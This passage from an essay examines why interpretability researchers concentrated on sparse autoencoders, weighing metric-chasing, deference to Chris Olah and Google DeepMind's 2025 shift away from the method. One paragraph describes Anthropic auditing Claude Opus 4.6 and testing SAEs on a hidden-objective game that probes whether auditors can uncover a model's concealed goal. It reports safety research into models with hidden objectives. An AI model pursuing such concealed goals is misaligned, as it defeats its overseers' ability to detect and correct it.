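Progress on SAEs was easy to measure, so a student choosing between work on a new activation rule and an open-ended study of neurons would have known that the activation rule was more likely to give a publishable result. This could draw people to SAEs even if they didn't think highly of the method.

Optimising for a metric can help a field make progress. In the discussion under Google DeepMind's review, Ngo suggested that AI research as a whole had once tried to understand thinking, but set that aside with the rise of deep learning to improve on more legible metrics. The field then made enormous progress, because models that scored better usually also did more of what people wanted. SAEs that scored better on the standard chart, however, often weren't better at anything else. The concentration of researchers on SAEs and the use of a measure that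 didn't track usefulness did more harm together than either would have done alone.

Baseline comparisons also came late, since neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's 2024 paper fully compared SAEs with linear probes. Casper had complained in February 2023 that interpretability researchers in AI safety worked on a relatively small set of problems, so they were already concentrating their efforts before SAEs.

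A harsher explanation is that researchers deferred to Chris Olah. A commenter on Google DeepMind's review wrote that the community should reflect on its "genius worship culture", citing Olah as the example. The commenter added that one approach had dominated for years and that the outcome was "entirely foreseeable".

The commenter was almost certainly Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety. The commenter recalls leaving interpretability out of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a 2021 paper that Hendrycks wrote with Nicholas Carlini, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt. The comment also links to two earlier criticisms, and Hendrycks is an author of both. In the more recent one, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that years of effort have failed to give insight into how AI behaves, because the field rests on a flawed assumption.

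Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, has been very influential. He was first author on *Zoom In*, and Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes him as one of the first to attempt a truly systematic programme for opening the black box.

Hendrycks can also cite a prediction he made well in advance, but he was sceptical of mechanistic interpretability in general. He would presumably have been just as sceptical of the neuron research and weight decomposition that SAEs are supposed to have crowded out. His prediction is therefore better evidence that the whole field was too optimistic than that it chose the wrong method.

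Deference to Olah also doesn't explain some of what happened. Cunningham and colleagues, none of them at Anthropic at the time, published their SAE paper before Anthropic did. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had their own experienced teams, which took up SAEs, changed the design and published the faults they found. Anthropic's 2024 paper cited several of its critics and listed its own limitations at length. Olah told The New York Times that year that there were "lots of other challenges ahead of us". Still, people can defer to someone without silencing critics. If a respected researcher works on a problem, others may assume it is tractable without checking.

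Many readers apparently disagreed with the comment, since its writer added a note expressing surprise at the number. One reply called hero worship a general fault of society, but one with some value as motivation. Another granted that people sometimes treat a rare genius's influence as infinite, but argued that a few individuals do matter far more than most. Neither addressed the specific charge about interpretability. Olah and his colleagues do not seem to have replied publicly.

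### What happened after March 2025

If concentration on SAEs had been holding back other work, one might expect researchers to switch to other methods after a leading team said the field was over-invested. Some well-known researchers did. Members of Google DeepMind's team worked on probes for Gemini and on models that reason at length. In November 2025, Gao published models with sparse weights, and Arora and colleagues released their neuron study.

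The dates don't show that the announcement caused these moves. Apollo had published its first weight decomposition in January 2025, two months before it, and Conmy said he had begun to move away soon after the first experiments. The announcement and the negative results also appeared in the same post, so their effects can't be separated. Hendrycks thanked Nanda for publicly explaining the team's change of direction and remarked that "most people pivot quietly". If so, a list of well-known names will miss most of the people who left.

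Some readers also took the decision to be broader than it was. The newsletter edition of Hendrycks and Hiscott's article describes Google DeepMind as deprioritising mechanistic interpretability, while the edition on the AI Frontiers website correctly refers to sparse autoencoders. In April, a month after the decision, Amodei published an essay in which he called for more work on interpretability and hoped for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. A student who read both that spring would have received opposite signals about the field from leading laboratories.

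Lamsiyah and colleagues' survey includes more SAE studies from 2025 than from 2024, and more still from 2026. They date papers by the final version, so part of the rise in 2025 must reflect work begun before March, though that explanation is weaker for 2026. The number of AI papers of all kinds has also been growing, and the count doesn't show whether SAEs kept their share of interpretability research.

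The way researchers used SAEs may have changed more than the number who used them. Many of the later papers apply SAEs to tasks such as steering, unlearning or finding hypotheses in text, or test whether the latents mean anything. Google DeepMind had asked for work of roughly this kind. But researchers still published new designs, and Google DeepMind's release of *Gemma Scope 2* in December 2025 made it easier to keep using SAEs. Someone who switched from designing SAEs to steering with them would still count as an SAE researcher in the survey.

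### Whether it helped that the two laboratories disagreed

From March 2025 until late 2026, Anthropic put far more into sparse decomposition than Google DeepMind did. This was close to the favourable case in Zollman's simulations, in which committed groups with different opinions share what they find. Both laboratories published much of their work, and Marks and Nanda argued about it in public.

The labs' disagreement led to some results that probably would not exist if they had all abandoned the method. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic could trace where the answer of 491 came from because it had kept working on transcoders and attribution graphs. It had also kept training SAEs, so it could test them again on the hidden-objective game, this time against natural language autoencoders. SAEs did not reliably help. This was one of the more informative results against them because the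 game tests discovery, the use their defenders thought suited them best.

If both laboratories had kept SAEs as their main project, Google might still have put probes into Gemini, since probes need little compute and worked well. It seems less likely that the team would have written *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which gave other researchers rules about baselines to adopt or dispute.

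These gains are real but modest. Attribution graphs appeared in the same month as Google DeepMind's decision, so Anthropic had developed them before the two teams diverged. The split was also less complete than the headlines suggested. Google DeepMind kept using SAEs for exploration and released hundreds more, while Anthropic's auditors used simple steering vectors when those worked. Each team was dividing its own effort among methods, which is another way to get the benefit Kitcher describes.

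### What nobody observed

The answer depends on how much more SAE research and its rivals would have achieved with extra people, which no one knows. If the first few additional researchers studying neurons would have made rapid progress, the field lost a lot by having almost nobody on that work in 2024. But ten more people that year might have achieved little if neurons could only be studied properly once AI agents could run thousands of experiments, as Goodfire's did in 2026.

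The invented example also assumes a fixed number of researchers, 100, and Kitcher called the same assumption in his own models unreasonable. SAEs brought new people into interpretability, some of whom may have come because SAEs were easy to try or because they had talked to Golden Gate Claude. Without SAEs, they might have worked on neurons or on something outside interpretability. The concern that SAEs crowded out other methods is serious only for researchers who would otherwise have worked on a neglected one.

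A fair comparison would also need a second research community with the same models and people, in which Anthropic never published *Towards Monosemanticity* or Google DeepMind ran its test a year earlier. Researchers could still test part of this by training an SAE of the 2023 design on a model that was public in early 2024 and comparing it with a good probe at detecting harmful requests, using no later tools. If the SAE did clearly worse, that would show that researchers could have found the evidence then, but not whether they would have acted on it.
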